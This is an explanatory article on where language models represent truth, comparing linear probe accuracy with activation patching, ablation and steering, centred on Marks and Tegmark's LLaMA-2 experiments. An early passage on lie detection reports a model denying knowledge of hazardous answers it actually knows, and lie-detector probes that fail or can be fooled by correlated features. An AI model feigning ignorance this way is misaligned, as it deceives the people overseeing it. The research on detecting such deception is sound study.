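# Where language models hold truth and where they compute or use it: probe accuracy compared with patching and ablation

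## What it means to read, compute or use a truth value inside a model

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and gives a score to every possible next word, producing many intermediate numbers, called activations, along the way. In the early 2020s researchers found that a very simple classifier trained on these activations can often predict whether the sentence a model has just processed is true. The finding raised hopes of a lie detector that uses a model's activations instead of its words. A classifier's success at some place in the network shows that information about truth is available there, but not that the model computed the truth value there or that its answer depends on what is stored there. To find that out, experimenters have to change the activations and observe the output, and the two kinds of experiment do not always identify the same place.

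### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most models. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that works on each position separately. The heads and the MLP add their outputs to the vector, so the vector after layer 10 is the original one plus the outputs of all the heads and MLPs in the first ten layers. This running sum is called the residual stream. At the last position, the model turns the final vector into scores, or logits, one for each possible next token.

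Components only add to the residual stream, so what an early layer writes stays there until a later layer cancels it, even if later layers no longer use it. Attention moves information between positions, so the truth value of a statement may be represented at the statement's full stop in one layer and at the last word of the prompt a few layers later. A "place" in these experiments is therefore a layer and a token position, and sometimes a single head or neuron.

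### What counts as truth, and why its location matters

"Truth" here refers only to whether a simple factual statement is true or false, as in *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023). One of the paper's false statements is "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four." Marks and Tegmark chose simple statements that their models were very likely to get right because the experimenters supply the labels, and a statement that the model gets wrong would make the results harder to interpret.

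Plain material also has a weakness, because true sentences tend to be likely ones. For statements that place a city in a country, Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B gives the text. When the statements are negated, the correlation is −0.63. For example, the country the model rates most likely after "The city of Paris is not in" is still France. A classifier trained only on the statements without "not" might therefore have learned to recognise likely text rather than truth.

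The practical interest comes from lie detection. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, count a statement as a lie when the model asserts something it believes to be false, and they take its belief to be what it consistently asserts under no pressure to lie. A linear classifier on the activations is the detector of such lies that needs the least compute, at one dot product per response, and it might catch a lie that leaves no trace in the transcript. But whoever builds one has to choose which layer it reads. For a probe of false statements in censored Chinese models, *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) uses layer 47 of one model and layer 20 of another.

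The choice of layer can determine whether a detector works. Al Zami and colleagues describe a set of lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests had shown that it knows. A published probe at layer 20 of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scores an AUROC of 0.12 on this set. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case (here a lie, in truth probing a true statement) above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect and 0 is perfectly inverted. This probe therefore usually ranks honest answers above lies, while a probe trained in the same way at the model's middle layer ranks them well. Even a good score needs careful interpretation, because nearly all the lies in the set (125 of 139) are denials of knowledge, and checking only whether a reply is a denial gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using the activations.

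Such stand-ins for truth are common. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on data in which truth conflicted with a concept that usually accompanies it: how likely the response is, whether it complies with an instruction, or whether it fits the belief of a character the model is playing. Each probe failed at least one test.

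### Readable, computed, used

Truth is readable at a place in a model if a linear classifier can recover it from the activations there. It is computed at a place if a component there produces the truth value from inputs that did not yet carry it. It is used at a place if changing the value there changes the output as a changed truth value should. For example, changing a stored "false" to "true" should make a model that was about to answer FALSE answer TRUE. An intervention that simply damages the model will also change its output, but that is no evidence that the damaged part held a truth value.

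### Probes and the probe curve

The classifier in question is a linear probe. To train one, an experimenter runs the model on some hundreds or thousands of labelled statements, saves the residual stream vector x at one layer and one token position, and fits a weight vector w and a constant b so that

p(true | x) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

comes out high for true statements and low for false ones. The model itself stays as it was. The vector w is a candidate truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate.

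Logistic regression is the usual way to find w, but a simpler method is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. This gives the mean-difference (also called mass-mean) direction, w = μ_true − μ_false. Marks and Tegmark explain why the two methods can give different directions. If the model also represents another feature along a direction that is not at right angles to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts its weights to keep that feature from interfering. It may therefore classify perfectly with a vector that points somewhat away from the direction the model uses for truth. This tilt is harmless when the vector is only used for reading, but it matters when someone intervenes along it.

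A probe curve plots the accuracy or AUROC of a separate probe trained at each layer, measured on statements held back from training. In a typical case, *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) trains four types of probe on 80 percent of the statements, tests them on the other 20 percent, and finds that accuracy peaks in the middle layers for all its models and datasets.

A high point on the probe curve shows that the truth label, or something correlated with it in this dataset, is linearly available at that layer. A low point supports even less. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that information can be present in a form that a linear probe misses. For example, with two possible countries, one coordinate might hold a = +1 or −1 for the country a city is really in, and another might hold b = +1 or −1 for the country the statement names. The statement is true when a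 and b agree, so the two numbers determine its truth value. Yet if all four combinations are equally common, every linear score on a and b has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. If an MLP then multiplies a by b, the truth value becomes linearly readable and the probe curve jumps at that layer. In this case, the jump does mark a computation.

Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave an early warning about probe accuracy in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an older language model. They then trained the same kinds of probe on a control task, in which each word in the vocabulary had a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Because the labels were random, a probe could succeed only by memorising which word got which label. A linear probe reached 97.2 percent accuracy on the real task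 and 71.2 percent on the control task, while a probe with a hidden layer reached 97.3 and 92.8 percent. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe but only 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer.

Their linear probe for part of speech was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6), but it was clearly more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Word identity is probably easier to pick up from the first layer, and the probe could rely on it. The layer that seems to hold part of speech would therefore depend on whether we plot accuracy or selectivity.

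*Probing via Prompting* (2022) argues that a probe may still get help from the representation when labels are random, so the score on a control task does not cleanly measure the probe alone. Researchers still use control tasks in adapted forms. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, gives one random label to all states at the same position in a chain of reasoning, because position alone partly predicts the outcome being probed. Even a selective probe does not show whether the model relies on the information the probe reads. Testing that requires removing the information, as Elazar and colleagues did in amnesic probing, which *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) cites for this point.

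### Patching, ablation and steering

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the model into another. For truth the procedure goes like this:

1. Take two prompts that differ in one detail and in truth value, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada" and "The city of Chicago is in Canada", each followed by a request for a verdict.
2. Run the model on the true prompt and save its activations.
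3. Run it on the false prompt, but at one chosen place overwrite the activation h with the saved one, and let the rest of the run continue from there.
4. Record how far the output has moved towards TRUE, then repeat for other places.

If M is the logit of TRUE minus the logit of FALSE, the effect of the patch is

Δ = M(false prompt, with h replaced by h from the true prompt) − M(false prompt).

Many papers divide Δ by the whole gap between the two unpatched runs. This gives the normalized indirect effect (NIE), which is 0 when patching has no effect and 1 when it produces a complete switch. Marks and Tegmark patched LLaMA-2 this way to find where to probe.

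The direction of copying determines what a patching experiment tests. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish two designs. Copying an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests whether the activation is necessary to keep it. If a behaviour needs two parts at once, restoring either part alone does nothing, while damaging either part breaks the behaviour. If either part can produce the behaviour without the other, restoring one is enough to bring it back, and both must be damaged to break it.

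Heimersheim and Nanda also point out that a patch at layer N includes the results of everything computed in earlier layers. A successful patch at a late layer therefore does not show that this layer computed the patched information.

Ablation removes something and measures the loss. To ablate a component such as an attention head, the experimenter replaces its output with zeros (zero ablation), with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), or with its output on some other input (resample ablation). To ablate a direction, one takes a vector r of length 1 and subtracts from the residual stream its projection on r:

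x′ = x − (x · r) r.

After r is removed, x′ · r is zero for every statement, and the stream is unchanged in every direction orthogonal to r. If the model's verdicts then fail, but removing a random direction does no harm, the verdicts depended on something along r. If the verdicts don't fail, this shows only that the model can produce them without r at that place.

Steering adds a chosen direction v to x, whereas ablation subtracts one. The result is x′ = x + αv, where v is often the mean-difference direction and α sets the strength. If the output changes as intended, something downstream responds to v. This is weaker evidence that the model uses v on ordinary inputs, especially when α is large.

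### A toy model

The different tests are easiest to compare in a model whose workings are known. In the imaginary transformer used here, the residual stream at the last token position has only two coordinates, x1 and x2, which both start at zero. Layers 1 and 4 do nothing. Layer 2 gathers information from the earlier tokens, computes the truth value t (+1 for a true statement, −1 for a false one) and writes it into x1. Layer 3 copies x1 into x2. The model outputs TRUE if x2 is positive and FALSE if it is negative.

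In the table below, "swap" means patching the coordinate with its value from a run on a statement of the opposite truth value. True and false statements are equally common.

| After layer | State (x1, x2) | Probe on x1 | Probe on x2 | Swap x1 | Swap x2 | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 0) | 50% | 50% | no change | no change | no change |
| 2 | (t, 0) | 100% | 50% | answer flips | no change | answer flips |
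| 3 | (t, t) | 100% | 100% | no change | answer flips | answer flips |
| 4 | (t, t) | 100% | 100% | no change | answer flips | answer flips |

The probe on x1 is perfect from layer 2 to the end. But swapping x1 after layer 3 doesn't change the answer, because the value has already been copied to x2 and the output depends on that copy. Training the probe on both coordinates doesn't show which one the output uses. After layer 3, every true statement is at (1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1), so any pair of weights with a positive sum classifies perfectly. The mean-difference direction is (2, 2), which weights x1 and x2 equally even though only x2 still affects the output.

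Swapping the whole state flips the answer after layers 2, 3 and 4, because the rest of the run continues from the state of the other statement. This shows by which layer the truth value has arrived at this position, but not where the model uses it. To show that the output depends on x2 alone, the experimenter has to swap the parts of the state separately.

Finding where the model computes t takes a probe as well as patching. Patching the output of layer 2 flips the answer, but so does patching the output of layer 3, which only copies t. A probe distinguishes the two layers because it can read t from layer 3's input but not from layer 2's. This suggests that layer 2 computes t, although t may already be present in layer 2's input in a form the probe can't read.

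Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, combine probing with patching. They trained transformers to track a set of objects through a series of reshufflings, and derived in advance what probe curve and patching map each of four possible algorithms should produce. If a model applied the reshufflings one at a time, the share of sequences whose end state a probe could read would grow linearly with depth. If it merged neighbouring stretches in pairs, the share would grow exponentially. The trained models fell into two groups, which matched two of the four algorithms, and each model's probe and patching results always matched the same algorithm. Li and colleagues say such a match is necessary but not sufficient to show that a model uses the algorithm.

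Real networks also have something like the leftover in x1. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to close nested brackets of several types. A probe could read how many brackets were open (a correlation of 0.67 with the true number on the harder tasks), but ablating the directions it used did not lower accuracy. The models depended instead on a single attention link from each closing bracket to its partner. Blocking that link lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for a random link. Patching results were consistent with this, since patching restored nothing before the second layer's attention and everything after it.

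When Sharma and colleagues intervened on the inputs of the attention head itself, they found that the directions for depth and distance helped determine where it attended, which the earlier ablation had not shown.

### Where the causal tests fail

An ablation can miss a value that the model uses. Suppose the toy model's answer is now the sign of x1 + x2. After layer 3 the state is (t, t), so the sum is 2t. Setting x1 to zero leaves a sum of t, which has the same sign, so the answer doesn't change. Setting only x2 to zero has the same result. An experimenter who tests one coordinate at a time would conclude that the model uses neither, when it uses both. Removing the answer requires zeroing both coordinates together or ablating the direction (1, 1)/√2, which contains them both.

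A finer measure would have given a hint, because the sum drops from 2 to 1 in size even though the answer doesn't change. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences to accuracy. With ten copies instead of two, though, the sum would drop by only a tenth.

This kind of redundancy exists before any intervention, but in other cases later layers seem to repair the damage after an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated. Heimersheim and Nanda report that this made up about 70 percent of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads in several models, but described the process as imperfect and noisy. When later layers do this, an ablation understates what the component does in the intact model.

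In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose that some later components, which they call counterweights, always push against the verdict in proportion to the signal they receive, rather than activating only when another component fails. They tested this explanation on true/false verdicts in four models. If a neuron adds 10 to the logit difference and a counterweight contributes −4, the net effect is 6. Deleting the neuron also removes the −4, so the logit difference falls by 6 rather than 10, as if another component had made up the remaining 4. Of the 81 later directions they examined, 68 responded in proportion to the signal, 52 as counterweights and 16 by reinforcing it. They had picked these directions for their link to truth-related words, so the ratio may not hold for the whole network.

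In the same paper, Ahmad and colleagues explain why "removing" a component is a loose description. If a neuron's activation is 7 on a true statement and 5 on its false counterpart, the value that carries no information about truth is 6, halfway between. Zero ablation sets the neuron to 0, far beyond the false value, so any component that reads the neuron receives an extreme "false" signal for both statements. Ahmad and colleagues put every such intervention on a scale where +1 is the normal value, 0 is the neutral midpoint and −1 is the value for the opposite statement. Zeroing this neuron on the true statement gives −6. Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average, but it can still be far from neutral for a particular pair of statements.

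Interventions also create activations that no input would produce. In the second toy model, swapping x1 alone after layer 3 gives (−t, t), which never arises naturally, and because its sum is zero, the answer is undefined. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is a general risk. If the natural activations of a class fill a disc of radius r, a patched point that takes its first coordinate from the far right of the disc and its second from the top lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. In real models, they measured departures from the natural range when patching along a mean difference, reconstructing activations with sparse autoencoders (which break an activation down into many learned features) and swapping along learned directions.

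Often this is harmless, because nothing downstream responds to the odd part. But suppose the first toy model had an extra unit that forces the answer TRUE whenever x1 exceeds 3. The natural values of x1 are +1 and −1, so the unit never fires without intervention. If an experimenter adds 5 to x1 after layer 3, the model switches to TRUE, and the experimenter wrongly concludes that the model normally uses x1 after that layer.

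Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted dormant pathways of this sort in four real models to see how often interventions would run through them. When they trained a direction so that swaps along it would flip the model's choice between "he" and "she", 81 to 100 percent of the successful swaps depended mainly on the planted pathways, at least when the pathways drove single units outside their normal range. Measuring how far the patched activation was from natural ones did not reveal these cases. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 percent for one variant in which the search had to avoid the direction that actually carries the information. Liu and Chen treat these interventions in unmodified models as candidates for using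 dormant pathways, not confirmed cases, and their test is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual.

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, so on large models many researchers replace it with attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from a gradient. If a patch would change an activation by δ, its estimated effect on the output measure M is ∇M · δ. This works as long as M is roughly linear in the activation over the range of the change. Suppose the hard threshold in the first toy model is replaced with the smooth function tanh(3·x2). Moving x2 from −1 to +1 then changes the output by 1.99, but the gradient at −1 predicts a change of 0.06 because the curve is almost flat there.

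Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured such errors on the five components with the largest true effects. On factual recall in five models of up to 9 billion parameters, the average error was 42 to 69 percent of the range of true effects. They trace most of this error to nonlinear steps later in the network. A second-order correction removed little of the error on these tasks, though it worked much better on others. In GPT-2, on a task about which of two people receives an object, one attention head ranks 7th by exact patching and 27th by the gradient estimate.

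## Patching true and false statements in LLaMA-2

Marks and Tegmark used patching to choose where to probe LLaMA-2 for truth, whereas a common method is to train a probe at every layer and keep the layer with the best score. They first patched activations to find where a change could alter whether the model labeled a statement true or false, then trained probes at one of those places. Finally, they added the probes' directions back into the model and measured how much its answers shifted. Each direction therefore has both a probe accuracy and an intervention effect, and a direction that does well on one measure can do badly on the other.

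The first version of the paper, from 2023, covers Meta's LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-2-13B. The version published in 2024 covers LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters.

### The statements

Earlier work on truth probes used some statements that are hard to call true or false, such as "The earth avoids the sun", an example Marks gave in a talk about the paper. Marks and Tegmark therefore built most of their datasets from templates.

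| Dataset | Example or content | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | "The city of Baghdad is in China." (false) | 1,496 |
| Spanish translations | "The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'." (false) | 354 |
| Negated cities | the city statements with "not" | 1,496 |
| Negated translations | the translation statements with "not" | 354 |
| Number comparisons | one number is larger, or smaller, than another | 1,980 of each |
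| Compound statements | two city statements joined by "and" or by "or" | 1,500 of each |
| Likely and unlikely text | ordinary text with an expected or unexpected last token | 10,000 |

Several features of the datasets keep a probe from succeeding by a shortcut. Every city appears in one true and one false statement. Each country appears about as often in false statements as in true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than one ending in "France". The two halves of each "and" statement are uncorrelated, and each is true with probability 1/√2, or about 0.71, so half of the compounds are true. Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted ambiguous words from the translation list by hand.

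Marks and Tegmark also tested on three less tidy datasets from other researchers. Marks said in the talk that people who write their own data can fool themselves, and that good results on other people's statements make this less likely.

The last dataset in the table labels text by likelihood rather than truth. LLaMA-13B generated its passages, which are up to 100 tokens long and end with either the model's most likely next token or its 100th most likely. A probe trained on these passages to detect likely text provides a comparison for the truth probes, since true sentences also tend to be likely.

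### The patching map

The patching experiment uses a few-shot prompt, which contains solved examples of the task. Each example is a statement about a city, followed by "This statement is:" and the correct label, TRUE or FALSE. The last statement, "The city of Chicago is in Canada", has no label, and the model's next token is its answer. The second version of the prompt replaces "Chicago" with "Toronto".

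Marks and Tegmark patched the residual stream from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one layer and one token position at a time, covering every layer and every position from the city's name onwards. The results form a map. The model processes text from left to right, so its activations before the city's name are identical in both runs and patching them would have no effect. The tutorial *how to transformer mechanistic interpretability in 50 lines* gives a rule for reading such maps: information can move only to later positions and later layers.

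On LLaMA-2-13B, which has 40 layers, the patches that change the verdict fall into three groups.

Patching the token for the city's name before the first layer is the same as typing "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Marks and Tegmark think this token's activations in the early layers hold the model's representation of the city.

In layers 8 to 14, patching has an effect at the full stop that ends the statement and at the token next to it. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the model computes and stores the statement's truth value in this region. They note that Tigges and colleagues, in concurrent work, also found that a model collects information about a clause at the punctuation that ends it.

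**The later-layer activations at the last token of the prompt** already contain the answer. When Marks and Tegmark converted them directly into token scores in LLaMA-13B, "true", "True" and "TRUE" scored highest.

The full stop shows why a group covers only certain layers. If an experimenter patches it after layer 4, the vector from the Toronto run has little effect because it does not yet contain the relevant information. In the following layers, attention heads add information to the full stop from the earlier tokens, which still belong to the Chicago run, so the verdict remains FALSE. After layer 10, the patched vector contains the information from the Toronto run, and attention can carry it to the last token of the prompt. After layer 20, the patch comes too late because the last token has already received the information from the Chicago run.

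The first layer of a group therefore shows roughly when the information arrives, and the last layer shows when later positions have read the information they use. After that, the information can stay at the full stop as a leftover, like x1 in the toy model, and a probe might detect it there for many more layers.

Neither limit identifies the component that computes the truth value, because patching the residual stream also carries over everything that earlier layers wrote there. For example, an MLP at the full stop might compute the truth value in layer 9, or an earlier position might compute it and an attention head might copy it to the full stop. In either case, the group would start at about the same layer.

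Factual recall shows how much can happen inside one such group. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They copied the activation at the person's name after a given layer into all later layers at that position, and searched for the earliest layer at which the model still answered correctly. On average this was layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen3 8B.

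They then looked for layers the model didn't need by replacing their activations with ones from a different person's name. The model usually still needed several layers, often with gaps between them. In more than 80 percent of cases, a second, mostly deeper set of layers could also produce the answer, although it is unclear whether the models use these deeper sets without intervention. If LLaMA-2 treats "Toronto" in a similar way, several layers build up what the city's name contributes, and the layer where its group ends has no special role.

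Finding the responsible component takes a second round of patching, on single heads or MLPs. The tutorial does this for a two-layer model that has to complete "Her name was Alex Hart. Tomorrow at lunch time Alex". Patching the residual stream shows that the surname moves to the last position in the second layer. Patching individual heads then shows that two heads in this layer write it there, with one contributing most of the effect.

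Even a head that passes this test may only relay a result computed elsewhere. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, warn that a component can look important in activation patching because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers. To find the source of an ability, they copy a component's weights, instead of its activations, from a specialised model into the base model. For instruction following, this pointed to early components as the likely source, while heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the early components' output.

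The shape of the map is also not specific to truth. The walkthrough *Activation Patching the Residual Stream* (2025) asks Llama-3.3-70B which of three people shares a profession with Albert Einstein, and the map again starts at the subject's name, passes through positions in the middle of the prompt, and reaches the last token by layer 34 of 80. We would expect a middle group whenever a model collects information at one position before it answers at another. The effect at the full stop shows that some information about Toronto passes through it, but this could be the truth value, the city's real country, or just the city's name.

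The results also depend on the choice of prompts, because patching only reveals components that handle the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out. Swapping the city leaves "Canada" and the request for a verdict unchanged, so patching will miss any component that deals only with those, even if the answer depends heavily on it.

In the largest model, the middle group varies with the kind of statement. LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-2-13B collect information at the full stop for both cities and Spanish translations, while LLaMA-2-70B does so for cities but not for translations. Patching with one kind of statement may therefore identify the wrong place for another, even within the same model.

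### Adding a direction and measuring its effect

Marks and Tegmark probed the activation at the full stop, taken after the last layer of the middle group (layer 14 in LLaMA-2-13B). They reasoned that the representation of truth should be richest just before the information moves on.

If the full stop at the end of a statement holds a truth value, a truth direction learned from one topic should change the model's TRUE or FALSE answers on another. *The Geometry of Truth* tests this by training probes on one dataset, such as cities, and applying the resulting directions to Spanish translations. It adds the direction at the end of a false statement to see whether the model switches to TRUE, and subtracts it at the end of a true statement to see whether the model switches to FALSE. This test is more specific than swapping Chicago and Toronto, because a direction learned from cities has no information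 about what "silla" means. If that direction changes the answer on a translation, it must carry something the two topics share.

The size of the added vector has to be fixed somehow, and Marks and Tegmark let each probe determine it. They scaled the vector so that, by the probe's own measure, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. If δ is the mean difference μ_true − μ_false and w is the probe's weight vector, this gives

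θ = (w · δ / w · w) w.

The vector θ is the projection of δ on w. For the mean-difference probe, w = δ, so θ = δ. If w points in any other direction, θ is shorter, and at an angle of 60 degrees to δ it is half as long. Intervening with a logistic regression probe whose direction differs from the mean difference therefore shifts the model in a different direction and by a smaller amount.

The intervention is strong. Marks and Tegmark added θ at both positions in every layer of the group, which has seven layers in LLaMA-2-13B. These additions accumulate in the residual stream, so after layer 14 it contains up to seven copies of θ, or seven times the average distance between false and true statements at that layer. The model is unlikely to reach such a state without intervention, so even a large effect is limited evidence about how it processes an ordinary sentence.

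To compare directions, Marks and Tegmark used the normalized indirect effect. Let D be the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE, averaged over the test statements. Then

NIE (false to true) = (D for false statements with the intervention − D for false statements) / (D for true statements − D for false statements).

Suppose, using made-up figures, that D is −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, and that adding the direction raises D for false statements to +0.56. The intervention has covered 1.36 of the 1.6 gap, so the NIE is 0.85. The formula for subtracting the direction from true statements is the same, with true and false exchanged.

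The NIE can exceed 1. When used to make LLaMA-13B label true statements false, the strongest intervention had an NIE of 1.41. It moved the model's average verdict on these statements from TRUE with 77 percent probability to FALSE with 92 percent probability, so the model rejected them more firmly than it normally rejects false statements.

### Similar accuracy, very different effects

The table compares four directions. The figures for LLaMA-2-13B are from the published paper and those for LLaMA-13B from its first version.

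| Training data | Method | LLaMA-2-13B, false to true | LLaMA-2-13B, true to false | LLaMA-13B, false to true | LLaMA-13B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Cities | mean difference | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.28 |
| Cities and negated cities | mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.41 |
| Likely and unlikely text | mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.60 |

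The main result is the difference between the first two rows. Both directions come from the same city statements, layer and token, and they are about equally accurate as probes. But on LLaMA-2-13B the mean-difference direction closes most of the gap between false and true verdicts, while the logistic regression direction closes less than a fifth of it. Comparing the probes' accuracy alone would have given no reason to expect this. With the made-up baseline of −0.8 for false statements and +0.8 for true ones, an NIE of 0.13 would move false statements to −0.59, which is still clearly FALSE, and an NIE of 0.77 would move them to +0.43.

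Measuring the effect in probabilities exaggerates the contrast but does not create it. Heimersheim and Nanda caution that the same change in a logit can move a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. In the made-up example, if TRUE and FALSE share all the probability, the logit difference is −2.2 for false statements and +2.2 for true ones. Logistic regression would then close 19 percent of the gap in logits and the mean difference 71 percent, compared with 13 and 77 percent of the gap in probabilities.

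The exact values depend on the set-up. For LLaMA-2-13B, the first version of the paper gave effects of 0.21 and 0.24 for logistic regression on cities, and 0.77 and 0.81 for the mean difference. It also tested contrast-consistent search, which needs no truth labels and looks for a direction along which a statement and its opposite lie far apart. When all three methods used cities together with negated cities, the effects of turning false statements true were 0.37 for logistic regression, 0.49 for contrast-consistent search and 0.85 for the mean difference.

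Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated part of the experiment with their own software. They obtained 0.88 and 0.98 on LLaMA-2-13B for the mean-difference direction from cities and negated cities, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original. Their probe accuracies matched less closely, differing from the published ones by up to 10.53 percentage points. They did not repeat the intervention with logistic regression, so their results confirm that the mean-difference direction is effective but not how much the two methods differ.

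The gap between the methods depends heavily on model size. It is much smaller on LLaMA-2-70B, and logistic regression already reaches 0.52 in one of the two tests on LLaMA-13B. A direction from logistic regression can therefore be useful for interventions, but we can't tell from its probe accuracy whether it will work in a particular model. The likely reason is the tilt in logistic regression's weights, which can make the vector overlap only partly with what the later layers respond to.

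For the same reason, LLaMA-2-13B may still use the information this probe reads, despite the weak effect. The probe may read the signal that determines the verdict even if its weight vector points in a poor direction for changing that signal.

Adding negated statements to the training data raised the effect of the mean-difference direction on LLaMA-2-13B from 0.77 to 0.85 and from 0.90 to 0.97. Marks and Tegmark explain this with a second feature that correlates positively with truth in plain city statements and negatively in negated ones. If t is the truth feature and f is the second feature, and the mean difference is t + f for plain statements and t − f for negated ones, then averaging the two leaves only t. On this account, the direction from plain statements alone also contains f, which did nothing useful when Marks and Tegmark added that direction to the model.

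### A poor truth probe that changes verdicts

The last row of the table shows the opposite mismatch. The direction that separates likely from unlikely text classifies truth poorly, especially on negated statements, where true sentences are often the less likely ones, and on number comparisons, where likelihood and truth are almost unrelated. Yet adding it to LLaMA-2-13B's activations on false translations has an effect of 0.70, close to the 0.77 of the mean-difference direction from cities and more than five times that of the logistic regression direction from cities.

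Marks and Tegmark offer a partial explanation. They tested all the interventions on Spanish translations, where the probability of the text correlates with truth at r = 0.95. If the model's output on these statements depends partly on how probable the text is, an intervention that pushes towards "likely" will also push towards TRUE.

The prompt may encourage this. Its solved examples are also translations, so the likely sentences among them are mostly labeled TRUE and the unlikely ones FALSE. A model could continue the pattern correctly by judging either truth or likelihood, and the test doesn't show which one it is judging.

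This also affects how we should read the other rows. A direction from city statements might change verdicts on translations because it represents truth, or because it partly represents likelihood, which correlates with truth at 0.85 in those statements. The direction from cities and negated cities is less open to this objection, since likelihood correlates positively with truth in the cities and negatively in the negated cities. This direction also has the largest effect of the four.

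But the correlation can't be the whole explanation. It also applies to a logistic regression direction trained on the same likely and unlikely text, yet that direction had almost no effect in the first version of the paper (0.05 and 0.06 on LLaMA-2-13B, and 0.01 and 0.10 on LLaMA-13B). Its vector may have been too short or too tilted to have much effect, as with cities. Marks and Tegmark left open why the mean-difference direction from likely text works so well when it classifies truth so badly.

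Repeating the intervention on negated city statements, with negated examples in the prompt, would help to decide between the explanations, because the less likely sentences in that set tend to be the true ones. Adding the direction should push verdicts towards FALSE if it acts on the model's representation of how likely a sentence is, but still towards TRUE if it works because it happens to overlap with a truth direction.

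Another way to separate truth from likelihood is to make false answers likely. Von Klinski and colleagues show the model a scoring rule that rewards false answers, followed by example questions with wrong answers. The model is then more likely to answer the next question wrongly than correctly. The researchers built these prompts to test probes, but they would suit interventions equally well.

Even if tests separated truth from likelihood, the direction could still represent something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, so nearly all the true ones are also widely believed and easy to verify. A direction for "commonly believed" would pass all of their tests, both as a probe and as an intervention.

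## The depth at which truth becomes readable and the depth at which changing it matters

Marks and Tegmark probed each LLaMA-2 model at one layer, chosen from patching results. Comparing reading with intervening across a model's whole depth requires two curves, one showing probe accuracy at each layer and one showing how often an intervention changes the model's answer when its direction is taken from each layer. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) provides probe curves for four models, and *From Directions to Cones* (Yu, Bulusu and colleagues, 2025) provides intervention curves for five. Both papers test Gemma-2 2B and Gemma-2 9B, two open models from Google. In these models, truth becomes readable several layers before the intervention starts to flip answers, but differences between the experiments account for an unknown part of the gap.

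### Simple facts early, counting and arithmetic late

Poulis and colleagues rank their statements by the number of operations needed to check them.

| Task | What the check requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| F0 | one fact | "The city of Boston is in the United States." |
| F1 | one fact and a negation | "The city of Boston is not in Australia." |
| F2 | two facts joined by "and" | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany |
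| F3 | counting over two cities | exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France |
| F4 | counting over five cities | exactly 2 of the five are in Germany |
| F5 | two counts over six cities | exactly 2 of the six are in Germany and 1 in Greece |
| A1 | one arithmetic operation | 37 + 15 = 52 |
| A2 | two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 |
| A3 | three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 |

All the factual tasks concern the locations of cities, so harder tasks need more steps but not rarer knowledge. The false equations are off by at most 10, so they don't look absurd. For the main probe curves, the model's input is only the statement, with no question, and the probe uses the residual stream at the last token.

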